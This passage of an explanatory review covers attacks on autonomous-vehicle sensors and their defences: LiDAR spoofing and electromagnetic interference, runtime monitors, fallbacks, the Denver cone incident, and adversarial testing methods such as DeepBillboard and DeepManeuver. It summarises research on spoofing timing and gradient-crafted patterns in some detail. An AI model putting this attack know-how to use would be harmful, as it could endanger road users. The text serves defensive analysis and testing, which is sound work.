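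A companion paper, *Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan and Hasan, 2026), leaves the same doubt. It repeated the experiment in 400 scenes and reports success in 342 of them, or 85.5%. It describes a pipeline that attaches image features to each LiDAR point before PointPillars processes it. Such designs exist, but the detector has to be trained on the extra features, and the paper describes its model only as a pre-trained pipeline using PointPillars. It also reports no run using only the LiDAR half of the attack, so it doesn't show whether the camera half contributed anything.

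Even with a true fusion model, the experiment would not test whether anyone can produce the false signals on a road, which is the hard part and still an open question. A good detector should accept a realistic pedestrian that appears at the same place in both sensors, because a real pedestrian would look the same. Khan, Islam and Hasan list the obstacles themselves: cameras filter out much infrared light, bright lasers can saturate the image, and the two signals have to coincide to within about 10 to 50 milliseconds. Their broader claim that attackers can exploit fusion is well supported, but by the frustum attack and the cardboard boards rather than by this experiment.

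### Defences inside the sensor

Manufacturers can also make false signals harder to inject in the first place. A LiDAR calculates distance as

*d* = *ct*/2,

where *c* is the speed of light and *t* is the time between sending a pulse and receiving its echo. To place a false point, an attacker has to send light that arrives at the right time. A timing error of 100 nanoseconds moves the point by 15 metres.

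*Timing randomisation* makes the LiDAR fire at unpredictable moments, so that false points scatter instead of forming a convincing object. *Navigating Threats* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2024) compares nine LiDARs. None of the three from 2016 and 2017 has this feature, but five of the six newer ones do. With *pulse fingerprinting*, the LiDAR sends two pulses separated by a secret interval, such as 300 nanoseconds, and accepts only echoes with the same spacing.

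Both features were originally meant to stop LiDARs from interfering with each other, and they also help against injected objects. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) describes an injection attack on a vehicle's positioning and recommends randomised pulses as an effective countermeasure. But the protection depends on how random the timing is. *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception* (2024) cites tests on newer LiDARs in which existing attacks succeeded more than 35% of the time despite timing randomisation.

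Hiding an object requires less precision because the attacker doesn't need to know when the LiDAR will fire. They can drown out the real echo with rapid pulses. Fingerprinting doesn't reliably stop this, because a dense stream of pulses is likely to contain two about 300 nanoseconds apart. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, developed an adaptive version that works against fingerprinted LiDARs.

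*Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) notes that laser spoofing needs precise aim and continuous contact with the sensor, which are hard to maintain against a moving vehicle. Sato and colleagues addressed this by adding automatic tracking and aiming to their laser. Their removal tests with a vehicle running Autoware took place at 5 km/h, at night on a private road, with a human driver. The low speed was a safety precaution, but it means the tests provide little evidence about a car in normal traffic.

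The most recent response adds a second secret. Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, designed a LiDAR chip that varies both the interval between two pulses and the ratio of their strengths. For shot *k*, the receiver accepts a pair only if

|Δ*t* − Δ*t*ₖ| ≤ τ and |*r* − *r*ₖ| ≤ ε,

where Δ*t* and *r* are the measured interval and ratio, Δ*t*ₖ and *r*ₖ are the secret values, and τ and ε are the permitted errors. The ratio survives the journey because both pulses follow the same path to the same object and lose the same fraction of their strength. An attacker who matches the interval by luck now has to match the ratio as well.

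With a pedestrian 40 metres away and a laser flooding the receiver, the method preserved 73% of the LiDAR's points, while none survived without it. However, the researchers scanned an indoor scene at two laser strengths and applied the check to the recordings afterwards, rather than running it live on the chip. They tested only one attack, and they acknowledge that stopping an attacker who relays the LiDAR's own pulses would require further defences, since a relayed pulse carries the right fingerprint. If the pulses are truly unpredictable, though, the attacker can't relay a pulse before receiving it, so the false point can't appear closer than the relay device.

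Optical codes also don't protect the LiDAR's electronics. In *PhantomLiDAR* (NDSS 2025), Jin, Jiang and colleagues attacked LiDARs with electromagnetic interference instead of light, targeting the receiving circuit, the internal monitoring sensors and the part that steers the beam. Depending on the target and signal, the attack could scramble the point cloud, remove points, add them or make the LiDAR switch itself off, in which case a secret pulse pattern is no help. They found that these modules can pick up interference even in devices that have undergone strict compatibility testing.

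An attacker could also block a sensor, for instance by covering its window. A dead or blank sensor is much easier to notice than a false object, but it leaves the car with one fewer source to check the others against.

### What should the car believe when sensors disagree?

A *consistency check* looks for contradictions that an attacker failed to remove. Some checks compare sensors, for example by testing whether an object detected by LiDAR lines up with something in the camera image. Others test whether a single sensor's data is physically plausible. A solid car should block the laser, so it should leave a shadow behind it with few LiDAR points.

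Hallyburton and colleagues rebuilt several published checks and tested them against the frustum attack. CARLO, which rejects objects that too many laser points seem to pass through, stopped almost none of the attacks on fusion models. ShadowCatcher, which examines each object's shadow, did somewhat better, but between 58% and 91% of the attacks on those models still succeeded. ShadowCatcher also rejected between 64% and 97% of the real objects, which would make it unusable in a car. The original code was not available, so the rebuilt checks may differ from the originals.

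CARLO also made a new attack possible, in which false points placed behind a real car make the car seem transparent, so CARLO deletes it. In simulation, this worked more than 40% of the time against cars 50 metres away. A component that can remove objects from the scene should be scrutinised as closely as the detector it protects.

Better checks would compare quantities that the attacker doesn't control. The frustum attack works because the camera data can't show that the distance is false. Radar measures distance independently, so it might help detect the attack, but none of the detectors in that study used radar.

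However well a system detects conflicts between its sensors, it also needs a rule for resolving them. Suppose that three sensors each have a 10% chance of reporting an object that isn't there and a 10% chance of missing one that is, and that their errors are independent.

| An object counts as real if reported by | Phantom accepted | Real object missed |
|---|---|---|
| Any one sensor | 27.1% | 0.1% |
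| At least two sensors | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three sensors | 0.1% | 27.1% |

If a car brakes whenever any one sensor reports an obstacle, an attacker can make it brake for nothing by fooling a single sensor. If it brakes only when all the sensors agree, fooling one is enough to hide a pedestrian. A majority vote is a compromise between these rules, but it gives every sensor equal weight. At night, the LiDAR may be the only sensor that clearly detects a person in dark clothing, and two weaker sensors would outvote it. The other sensors usually can't check the text on a sign, because only the camera can read it.

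The two errors also differ in severity. Missing a pedestrian can kill someone, while braking for a phantom usually causes a needless stop, with some risk of a rear-end collision. This is a reason for the car to trust any credible detection of a solid object in its path, at least until it is close enough to check. But anyone with a working LiDAR spoofer could then stop traffic at will. How hard the car should brake before it can check, and when it should give up and pull over, depend on its runtime monitor and fallback.

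## What can a runtime monitor detect, and what should the vehicle do then?

A *runtime monitor* checks the driving system while it operates and can trigger a fallback, such as slowing down or stopping. It has to detect an error early enough for the car to react, but it doesn't have to prevent the error. Besides comparing sensors with each other, a monitor can look for unfamiliar camera images, objects that move or change size implausibly, disagreement with a stored map, or a planned manoeuvre that would be unsafe.

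### Unfamiliar images

An end-to-end driving model may not produce a list of objects, which leaves a monitor little to check. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents a detector that needs only the camera images. A small neural network takes the current and previous frames from three cameras with overlapping views and checks whether the views are consistent with each other and with the previous frames. It labels the current frame as normal or as one of three attacks: blur from sound waves that disturb the camera's stabiliser, coloured stripes from electromagnetic interference, or small digital changes that create ghost objects.

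In the CARLA simulator, constant blur cut the driving score of an agent called Transfuser from 100 to 0.13, although its LiDAR still worked. The detector labelled all 4,450 test samples correctly, including 1,780 normal ones, and took 0.16 milliseconds per check.

This perfect score covers only attacks that the network was trained on, in the same simulator but on a different route. None of them involves a roadside object, so the result doesn't show whether the detector would catch patches or altered signs. Sahu and colleagues also left out adaptive attackers, arguing that evading the detector would require very precise sound or electromagnetic patterns.

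A detector that learns only what normal images look like could in principle catch attacks that nobody has anticipated. When the researchers tried this approach, the detector separated blurred images from normal ones but barely distinguished the other two kinds of attack from normal driving. Such a detector may also raise an alarm at the first snow of the year, which is unfamiliar but harmless.

### Objects that behave implausibly

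Suppose a screen on the back of a van makes a detector report a pedestrian. The "pedestrian" stays in the middle of the lane and keeps pace with traffic at 60 km/h, which no person on foot could do. *That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) presents PercepGuard, a monitor that checks whether an object's motion matches its label. A neural network classifies each object solely from the position, height and width of its bounding box over time, and PercepGuard raises an alarm if the result differs from the detector's label. The check doesn't depend on how the attacker produced the wrong label, so it might also help against a backdoored detector.

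The researchers tested patches that make the detector classify a car as a person. Adaptive attackers also tried to reshape the bounding box to pass PercepGuard's check. The table gives the results for the largest patches.

| Attacker | Test data | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware of PercepGuard | Real footage | 100% |
| Adaptive | Real footage | 86% |
| Adaptive, but PercepGuard also uses speed data | Simulation | 99% |
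| The same, and the attacker also falsifies LiDAR | Simulation | 98% |
| The same, but the attacker falsifies the car's speed sensor instead | Simulation | 85% |
| The same, and the attacker falsifies both | Simulation | 73% |

The speed data probably helped, but the rise from 86% to 99% is also partly due to the switch from real footage to simulation. Detection on real footage fell to 42% with a simulated projector that could alter more than half of the image.

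In road tests, the team used a 40-inch screen or a projector to show images and adversarial patterns on the back of a moving vehicle. PercepGuard detected 43 of 45 attacks, including the adaptive ones. The two it missed were at 2 mph, a speed at which a car moves much like a pedestrian.

Man and colleagues report that five frames, or 0.17 seconds at 30 frames a second, are enough for a decision. But their test footage has only five frames a second, so five frames span about one second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres. At 30 frames a second, objects move much less between frames, so five may not be enough.

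False alarms are a bigger problem. PercepGuard wrongly flagged about 5% of normal objects in the real footage. That footage contains some 130,000 objects in 1,600 clips of 40 seconds, or about 80 per clip. If the 5% rate held for all of them, the car would get about four false alarms every 40 seconds. The researchers recommend passing the alarm to the planner as a warning, without deleting the object.

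*Fight Fire with Fire* (2023), which proposes a competing defence, reports weaker results for PercepGuard, with an F1 score of 0.781 on 147 attacked sequences. This score combines the share of attacks detected with the share of alarms that are correct. The original paper's best rates would give about 0.97 with equal numbers of attacked and normal objects.

Other monitors check different properties of an object. *VOGUES* tests whether an object's parts behave consistently over time, to catch attacks on the tracker. It detected 97% of attacks with 3% false alarms, and adaptive attackers needed changes 30 times stronger than in earlier tracking attacks. *Exorcising "Wraith"* (2023) relies on nearby cars reflecting more LiDAR points than distant ones. For most of the attacks tested, it removes at least 70% of the forged cars, compared with less than 30% for the best earlier method. The paper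 includes only a preliminary study of adaptive attackers. *MirrorGuard* (2026) removes false LiDAR points that an attacker creates with a mirror.

These checks all need a reported object or false points to examine. If an attack hides a car completely, there is no bounding box to check for abnormal motion.

### Searching for a hidden car

An object that fools a LiDAR detector usually doesn't remove the laser points reflected by the car it hides. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *An Online Defense against Object-Based LiDAR Attacks in Autonomous Driving*, use these points to find it:

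1. The monitor removes the road surface from the LiDAR data and looks for a cluster of points in a rectangle ahead of the car.
2. If it finds a cluster where the detector reports no object, the car slows down.
3. A search program deletes small boxes of points from the cluster and runs the detector again. It learns from each result where to place the next boxes.
4. If deleting some points makes a car appear, the monitor repeats the deletion on the scans that follow. If the car appears in enough of them, the vehicle stops or changes lane.

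Zhang and colleagues report a high detection rate in simulation and on a real LiDAR testbed. They assume an attacker who knows the detector completely but uses existing attack methods and as few objects as possible. An adaptive attacker might scatter extra objects to make the search harder.

The search also has to finish in time for the car to stop. The researchers found that a common LiDAR detects vehicles reliably up to about 70 or 80 metres away. A car at 50 km/h needs 23 metres to stop, so from 70 metres it has about 3.4 seconds for the search, or longer if it slows down first. Above about 94 km/h, the stopping distance exceeds 70 metres. An earlier method that searched for the "shadows" of hidden objects took 36.5 seconds per scene. *Towards Real-Time Defense against Object-Based LiDAR Attacks in Autonomous Driving* describes later work on a faster version by much of the same team.

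Zhang and colleagues reject having the car brake for any solid cluster in its path without identifying it, because a billboard beside a bend can also appear straight ahead. A precise lane map would resolve many such cases.

### Disagreement with a map

A map-based monitor compares the perception system's output with the map. If the map lists a stop sign that the camera doesn't detect, the car can stop anyway. A detected sign that isn't on the map is harder to judge, because it may be fake or may have been put up that morning for roadworks. The map also can't reveal a pedestrian or parked car that perception misses.

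The closest evaluated example is the GPS rule in the CARLA agents TCP and NEAT, which checks the planned path against the route. The rule helped against steering attacks but not stopping attacks. It corrects the steering without raising an alarm, so it has no false-alarm rate to compare with other monitors'.

### Unsafe planned actions

A monitor can also check the planned manoeuvre itself, whatever reasoning produced it. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), which researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017, does this with explicit formulas. For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum safe gap is

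*d* = max(0, *v*ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v* + *a*ρ)²/2*b* − *u*²/2*c*).

*v* is the following car's speed, *u* is the front car's speed, and ρ is the following car's response time. The formula assumes the worst case, that the following car accelerates at *a* during the response time and then brakes at only *b*, while the front car brakes as hard as it can, at *c*. The first three terms give the distance the following car needs to stop, and the last gives the distance the front car covers while stopping.

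Take two cars at 50 km/h, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, *a* = 2 m/s², *b* = 6 m/s² and *c* = 8 m/s². The minimum gap is 6.9 + 0.25 + 18.5 − 12.1, or about 13.6 metres. If the real gap is 12 metres, the following car must brake. The table shows what the same rule does when its inputs are false.

| Perception error | Reported gap | Required gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 m | 13.6 m | The car brakes, correctly |
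| Distance overestimated by 20% | 14.4 m | 13.6 m | No braking |
| Front car's speed reported as 72 km/h | 12 m | 0.7 m | No braking |
| Front car hidden | None | None | No braking |
| Stationary phantom on an empty road | 20 m | 25.7 m | The car brakes for nothing |

The formula is calculated correctly in every row, but it protects the car only when the positions and speeds it uses are accurate. The speed error is realistic, since the frustum attack on LiDAR caused a similar one in simulation.

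Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025), in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, tested simpler safety rules in simulation by feeding false object data to an adaptive cruise control and an emergency braking system that brakes when a collision is less than 1.2 seconds away. In motorway runs where the car ahead disappeared from perception for more than 0.4 seconds, 27% ended in a collision because the system treated the car as new when it reappeared and braked about 0.6 seconds late. Phantom obstacles caused emergency braking in 42% of motorway runs.

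A cautious fallback that slowed the car when detections became unstable cut the collision rate from 27% to 9% and added 7% to travel time. The exact numbers deserve some caution because the paper reports occasional emergency braking in normal runs, but also a minimum time to collision of 1.6 seconds in those runs, which should never have triggered it.

### Handing over to a simpler controller

When a monitor detects a problem, another controller has to take over the driving. In the *Simplex* arrangement, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a complex controller normally operates the system while a simpler, thoroughly verified one stands by. A decision module repeatedly checks whether the simple controller could still recover if the complex one kept control for one more step. If it couldn't, the module immediately switches to the simple controller.

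A car at 50 km/h needs 23 metres to stop. The module makes ten decisions a second, and the car travels another 1.4 metres between them, so the module has to switch while a stationary obstacle is at least 24.4 metres away. If the car brakes as assumed, engineers can then guarantee that it will stop in time without verifying the neural network that normally drives.

The guarantee again depends on accurate inputs. If both controllers use the same object list and an attack has removed a parked car from it, nothing triggers the decision module to switch to the trusted controller. The trusted controller needs a separate source of information, such as a basic check that bypasses the neural detector and looks for LiDAR points from solid objects in the lane. This would help against an object that makes the detector fail, but not against a laser that removes the points from the LiDAR data.

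A cautious backup can also make the car less useful. Interfuser, the other agent that Sahu and colleagues tested, has a safety controller that restricts its actions, and they credit the controller with reducing the damage from attacks. But even without an attack, Interfuser drove slowly and stopped unnecessarily, so it completed only 74% of the route before time ran out.

### How often would the alarm be false?

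A monitor that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If one check in 10,000 produces a false alarm, it will average 3.6 false alarms an hour, or about one every 17 minutes.

Waymo's cars cover about 4 million miles a week (Stumpf, 2026, *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*). At an assumed average of 20 mph, that is 200,000 hours of driving, which would produce 720,000 false alarms a week. Unless attacks were very common, almost every alarm would be false.

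Testing for such a low rate takes a lot of data. The AD² test produced no false alarms in 1,780 normal samples, which supports a rate below about 1 in 600 with 95% confidence. At ten checks a second, a rate of 1 in 600 would still mean 60 false alarms an hour. Supporting a rate below 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence would take about 30,000 independent samples without a false alarm.

Engineers can reduce false alarms by requiring several alarms in a row before the car reacts. If false alarms are independent and each has probability *p*, the chance of *k* in a row is *p*ᵏ, which shrinks quickly as *k* grows. In practice, a reflection that causes one false alarm will often still be there a tenth of a second later and can cause another. The last column assumes that each false alarm has a 50% chance of being followed by another.

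| Alarms required in a row | Added delay | Distance at 50 km/h | One false reaction every… (independent) | One false reaction every… (50% repeat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None | 17 minutes | 33 minutes |
| 2 | 0.1 s | 1.4 m | 2,800 hours | 67 minutes |
| 3 | 0.2 s | 2.8 m | 28 million hours | 2.2 hours |
| 5 | 0.4 s | 5.6 m | Practically never | 8.9 hours |

In Ganiuly and colleagues' simulation, requiring an obstacle to appear in three consecutive frames before the vehicle brakes cut false emergency braking by 64%. Most of the phantom obstacles that had triggered braking lasted less than 0.3 seconds, but an attacker who could maintain one for longer would get past this rule. The rule also delays braking for real obstacles, such as a child stepping into the road.

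An attacker can also exploit the rule by leaving gaps between attacked frames. Sahu and colleagues blurred only every eleventh frame, about twice a second, and Transfuser's score still fell from 100 to 36 because of two collisions with other vehicles. They tested this on one short route, and the scores varied a lot between settings. A monitor that needed two alarms in a row would not have reacted, even if it had recognised every blurred image, because no two attacked frames were consecutive. Counting alarms over a longer period, such as three within two seconds, would catch this pattern if the monitor checked every frame.

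### Slowing, asking for help or stopping

The least disruptive response to a doubtful alarm is to slow down. Going from 50 to 30 km/h cuts the stopping distance from 23 to 10 metres and gives the sensors more time to scan the scene. If the alarm is false, the passengers lose a few seconds. Hard braking is riskier because a driver behind may not react in time, so it makes sense only when a collision seems imminent.

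A car can hand over to a human driver only up to Level 3. Even then, if the driver needs five seconds to understand the scene and take the wheel, a car at 50 km/h will travel 69 metres in that time, so it must be able to handle the immediate danger itself.

A remote assistant can look at the camera images and advise the car. This helps against many printed patterns, which people see as stickers or odd artwork, but it takes too long when an obstacle is 20 metres ahead. It also depends on a working data connection and enough staff. If assistants spent 30 seconds on each of the 720,000 weekly false alarms in the earlier example, the work would take 6,000 hours a week, or about 150 full-time employees.

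If the car can't safely continue, it tries to reach a *minimal risk condition*, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Stopping in a parking bay is usually safe, but stopping in a motorway lane, on a level crossing or in a tunnel filling with smoke may be more dangerous than driving on slowly. A good fallback therefore plans a route to a suitable place, which requires some working perception. An attacker who can trigger the fallback may also be able to choose where the car stops.

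### Traffic cones in Denver

In autumn 2026, a man in Denver repeatedly stopped Waymo's robotaxis without fooling their sensors. He blocked them with his Toyota and traffic cones, then threw eggs at them. Waymo's cars treat cones as marking areas they must not enter (Tangermann, *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*, 2026). According to Stumpf, police linked the man to about 30 incidents after the service opened in September. *Man has trapped Waymos in cones and egged them 30+ times* (Police1, 2026) reports that his car was registered to a company that leases vehicles to a rival ride-hailing company.

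None of the monitors described above would have helped, because the cones and the Toyota were real and the cars were right to detect them and stop. This was an availability attack that exploited the cars' cautious response. The reports describe no crash or injury, but a passenger in a stopped car would have been trapped next to the attacker, so stopping is not necessarily safe.

Programming the cars to ignore cones would create a worse problem, because a car can't easily tell whether a road worker or a prankster put out a cone. ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026) describes a Waymo on Highway 101 that drove through cones into a construction zone and sped up with a passenger inside.

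A better approach would keep the cautious rule but give the car a way to escape. The car could recognise when a vehicle blocks its path and a person then places cones around the car, alert a remote assistant, and reverse or drive around the cones once the assistant confirms that the way is clear. This permission would need safeguards, since a mistaken assistant could send the car into real roadworks.

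Legal deterrence was also weak. The district attorney's office told the *Denver Post* that it didn't believe a crime had occurred because there was no damage, although officials were still collecting evidence. Waymo disagreed, citing the cost of cleaning cars and taking them out of service. Stumpf puts the cleaning cost at up to $2,000, while Tangermann puts the total cost of the incidents at roughly $2,000.

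## How should a driving system be tested against an attacker?

A manufacturer has to attack its own vehicles to find out whether a filter, a backup sensor or a runtime monitor stops an attack, because the result depends on the rest of the car. Such adversarial testing looks for the situation in which the system fails most reliably, rather than measuring how often it fails in the situations it is likely to meet, as ordinary testing does.

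### From one image to a production car

Engineers can attack a driving system at several stages, which become more realistic and more expensive towards the bottom of this table.

| Stage | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Digital inputs to one model | How far a worst-case change can shift the model's output | Tracking, planning, the car's motion, and whether anyone could produce the change on a road |
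| Closed-loop simulation | Whether errors build up into a crash, over thousands of runs | Real light, real sensors, printed materials |
| Hardware in the loop | Delays and overload on the car's actual computer | Usually the real sensors |
| Scaled vehicle | Effects on a real camera and a moving platform, cheaply | The speed, sensors and software of a full-size car |
| Closed track | Whether a full-size car stops for a real, marked object | Busy traffic, rare weather, large numbers of runs |
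| Red team on a production vehicle | Whether skilled people can get past the complete product | Attacks the team didn't think of or had no time for |

In a *closed-loop* test, the system's commands move the car, which changes what its sensors record next. In an *open-loop* test, engineers record the commands but don't let them move the car. Open-loop results can overstate an attack's effect, because a car may correct a steering error a moment later, or understate it, because small errors may add up until the car leaves its lane.

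Companies already use most of these stages for ordinary safety testing. Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed one expert at each of nine companies in six countries for *In the Driver's Seat*, and nearly all described a mix of simulation, hardware and vehicle tests. One said that software simulation is enough for some functions but can't expose hardware failures or delays. None of the nine main interview questions concerned deliberate attacks, so the study doesn't show how many of the companies test for them. The researchers recruited seven of the nine experts through their own contacts, so the sample is a weak guide to the wider industry.

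### What simulators leave out

The *reality gap* is the difference between a simulated run and the same run in reality. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) maps 235 studies of the gap and describes two ways it can make a test unreliable. A simulator that is more benign than the real world creates false confidence, because real failures never appear in it. A simulator can also create false alarms, which lead engineers to investigate failures that no real car would have.

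Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) observed both in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*. They drove a small car with a camera and depth sensor around indoor tracks with obstacles, then repeated the runs with some or all of the set-up simulated. The table shows how many runs ended in a collision or off the track.

| Driving system and track | Real car | Full simulation | Real car, simulated sensor data | Real car, virtual objects added to real sensor data |
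|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular, difficult track | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end, difficult track | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |

When the researchers gave the modular system the true positions of the obstacles, the real car completed all eight runs, so the system's perception had caused the failures. They had not appeared in simulation because the simulated sensor data was too clean. There were few runs and nobody was attacking the car, but an attack on perception would target the part of the system that the simulator reproduced worst.

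*Mixed reality*, the last column, matched the real car's failures best. In an attack test, however, the virtual object would be the attack itself, so the light falling on the sticker would still be simulated even though the car and the street would be real. This weakness matters less in ordinary testing.

Light is hard to simulate because a camera continually adjusts its exposure, and glossy vinyl can reflect a low sun straight into the lens. Rain leaves drops on the lens and causes stray LiDAR echoes. Many simulators simplify or omit these effects. They also usually send the driving stack a finished image or point cloud without simulating the sensor's electronics. Such a simulator can't test an attack that exploits a camera's line-by-line scanning or sends electromagnetic interference into a LiDAR's circuits, unless someone has modelled those parts in detail.

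### How a test generator searches for failures

Even a simple scene has too many combinations of speed, light, position and timing for engineers to try them all. A test generator uses the result of each simulation to choose the next ones. The algorithm in *SafePlanner* (2026), which tests a driving system's planner, is typical of the method:

1. Choose the parameters that may vary, such as the other vehicles' speeds, and a few starting scenarios.
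2. Change the scenarios slightly at random (mutation).
3. Simulate each new scenario with the driving system in control.
4. Score how close each run came to breaking a safety rule, and save any run that broke one.
5. Keep the most dangerous scenarios and return to step 2, until the budget runs out.

The score makes this more efficient than random trials. If *g*(*t*) is the gap to an obstacle at time *t* and *r*(*t*) is the gap that a safety rule requires, a suitable score for scenario *s* is

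*F*(*s*) = min over *t* of [*g*(*t*) − *r*(*t*)],

with a negative value meaning a violation. Suppose a car must keep at least one metre from a stationary vehicle with a sticker on it. In one run it stops 7 metres away (a score of 6), and in another, with the sun lower, it stops 2.5 metres away (a score of 1.5). Both runs pass, but the second tells the generator to try an even lower sun. A score that recorded only "crash" or "no crash" would treat the two runs as equal and give the search no direction.

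A search can get stuck on a scenario that is fairly dangerous but that no small change makes worse. *From Conflicts to Collisions* (2026) uses random restarts to address this. It also splits the search into two stages, first finding scenes with many conflicts between vehicles and then mutating those scenes into collisions. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) saves time by picking out the riskiest moments of a simulated drive and varying only those, for example by changing how the nearest vehicle steers.

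The search also needs limits on what the attacker may do, or it will find crashes that no car could avoid, such as when another driver swerves into its side. *Discovering Adversarial Driving Maneuvers against Autonomous Vehicles* presents Acero, which looks for hostile manoeuvres that make the tested car break one of seven formal safety requirements. Another seven constraints keep the attacking driver out of danger and within traffic law. Acero then groups similar attacks so that developers can fix a shared cause instead of addressing hundreds of crashes separately.

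### Searching for a pattern

Random mutation works for a dozen parameters but not for a printed pattern, because even a small pattern of 100 by 100 coloured dots has 30,000 values to set. Researchers therefore calculate the gradient, which shows whether to raise or lower each value to increase the network's error. This requires full access to the network, which a manufacturer has when testing its own car.

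Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018), in *DeepBillboard*, were early users of this approach for roadside objects. They filmed a blank billboard, 6 feet by 4, from a passing car, and calculated one pattern that would shift a network's steering output in as many frames as possible. They then printed the pattern and filmed it at 20 mph in sunny, cloudy and dusk conditions. In 268 of 900 frames, the steering error exceeded 19.8 degrees. An error that large, held for a third of a second at that speed, would take a car about a metre off course:

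8.9 m/s × 0.33 s × sin 19.8° ≈ 1.0 m.

A human drove the car throughout because the researchers had no autonomous vehicle. The attack also showed a reality gap: averaged over the three conditions and two patterns, the calculated steering error was about 24 degrees, but the printed boards produced only about 13.

Filming first and calculating afterwards has a further weakness. Once the pattern pushes the car off its original path, the camera records the billboard from angles that the calculation never included. von Stein, Shriver and Elbaum (2023), in *DeepManeuver*, solved this by running the search and a driving simulator together. At each step *n*, their program adjusts the pattern η to minimise

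*L*(*f*(*x*ₙ + η), target) + Σ *L*(*f*(*x*ₜ + η), ψₜ), summed over all earlier steps *t*.

Here *x*ₜ is the camera image at step *t*, *f* is the network's steering output, ψₜ is the steering the car carried out, and *L* measures the difference. The left-hand term pushes the car towards the attacker's target at the current step. The sum keeps the pattern's effect on earlier images unchanged, since otherwise the car would not have reached its present position. The simulator then moves the car one step, and the process repeats.

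Von Stein and colleagues simulated attacks meant to steer a car off a straight road. When the aim was to steer left, their reimplementation of DeepBillboard succeeded in 3 of 1,500 runs, and DeepManeuver succeeded in 21% to 30%, depending on the pattern's resolution. Both methods succeeded in nearly all runs when the aim was to steer right. The researchers attribute the difference to training data with more right turns than left, so the attack also uncovered an ordinary defect that the developers could fix.

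Zhang, Keung and colleagues (2026), in *UniAda*, extended the search from steering to steering and speed together. UniAda calculates one faint pattern for a whole video and adds it to every frame. It gives each control a loss of

(1/β) exp(−*d*Δ/β),

where Δ is the change in the model's output, *d* is +1 or −1 for the direction the attacker wants, and β sets how sharply the loss falls as the output moves that way. The program minimises a weighted sum of the two losses over all frames. If the speed error is growing faster than the steering error, it shifts weight to steering, so that neither is neglected. Compared with fixed equal weights, this raised the average steering error on one model from 22 to 29 degrees.

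The researchers tested UniAda on 14 short videos, seven simulated and seven real, and three end-to-end models.

| Model | Videos | Average steering error | Average speed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CILRS | Simulated | 29.2° | 22.3 km/h |
| CILR | Simulated | 25.6° | 19.6 km/h |
| MotionTransformer | Real | 3.5° | 11.0 km/h |

These are open-loop results at the first stage of testing. The pattern couldn't be printed on a roadside object because it covers the entire image, including the sky, and changes each pixel by at most 2 of 255 brightness levels in simulated videos and 5 in real ones. The researchers also measured the errors on the same frames they had used to calculate the pattern. The driving models CILR and CILRS date from 2019. UniAda is useful for comparing models cheaply during development, but its scores don't establish that a car would crash or that it is safe from attack.

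### Two experiments on real hardware

*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* reports tests on small robots, with detailed results for one that followed a track using a single camera. Each attack was tested in ten trials, each with five seconds of normal driving and eight seconds under attack. False lane lines from a projector raised the average steering deviation from 0.02 to 0.27 in the robot's own steering units.

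Only the projector attack was physical. In the others, the researchers altered images, commands or timing inside the robot's software. One of these, which repeatedly calculated gradients, cut the frame rate by 69%, but only because the calculation ran on the robot's own computer. A printed pattern would not lower the frame rate this way, because an attacker would calculate the pattern in advance.

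The robots travelled at 1 to 2 metres a second. Above 3 metres a second, their normal steering became unsteady enough to make the effect of an attack harder to distinguish. The researchers didn't record whether a robot left its lane.

Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, used a full-size Audi Q8 with a LiDAR and six cameras. They trained three models to predict the car's path from 97 numbers describing its motion, its lane and the ten nearest road users. They ran each model live at three intersections, once without an attack and once under each of two attacks. Without an attack, the predicted end point was within 9 centimetres of the true one. A one-step gradient attack moved the predicted end point by about 2 to 3 metres, and a ten-step attack moved it by about 5 to 8 metres.

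The predictions never steered the car, so this was an open-loop test in a real vehicle. The attack bypassed the sensors and changed the 97 input numbers directly, each by up to 0.05, regardless of its unit. That is probably 5 centimetres for the position of another car. If lane curvature is measured per metre, as is usual, the same change makes a straight road look like a bend with a radius of 20 metres. Part of the 8-metre error may therefore be a reasonable response to a badly wrong input. The experiment shows how strongly a path predictor depends on accurate perception, but not whether any object on the road could cause such errors.

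### Why 300 clean runs don't rule out an attack

If a driving system completes about 300 independent test runs without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 1%. This bound applies only to the mix of conditions from which they drew the runs.

Suppose a car always fails in two out of every 1,000 combinations of sun angle, distance and pattern, and never in the other 998. With combinations picked at random, it has a 55% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure (0.998³⁰⁰). The engineers' conclusion would be correct, since the average failure rate is only 0.2%. But an attacker who finds one of the two bad combinations and recreates it will succeed every time. If condition *c* occurs with frequency *w*ₑ and causes a failure with probability *p*ₑ, where the subscript marks the condition, the test estimates

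Σ *w*ₑ*p*ₑ,

while the attacker cares about the largest *p*ₑ. A bound on the average places almost no limit on the largest value when the condition that produces it is rare.

The DeepBillboard results contain a real example. The table gives the share of frames in which the steering error exceeded the danger threshold.

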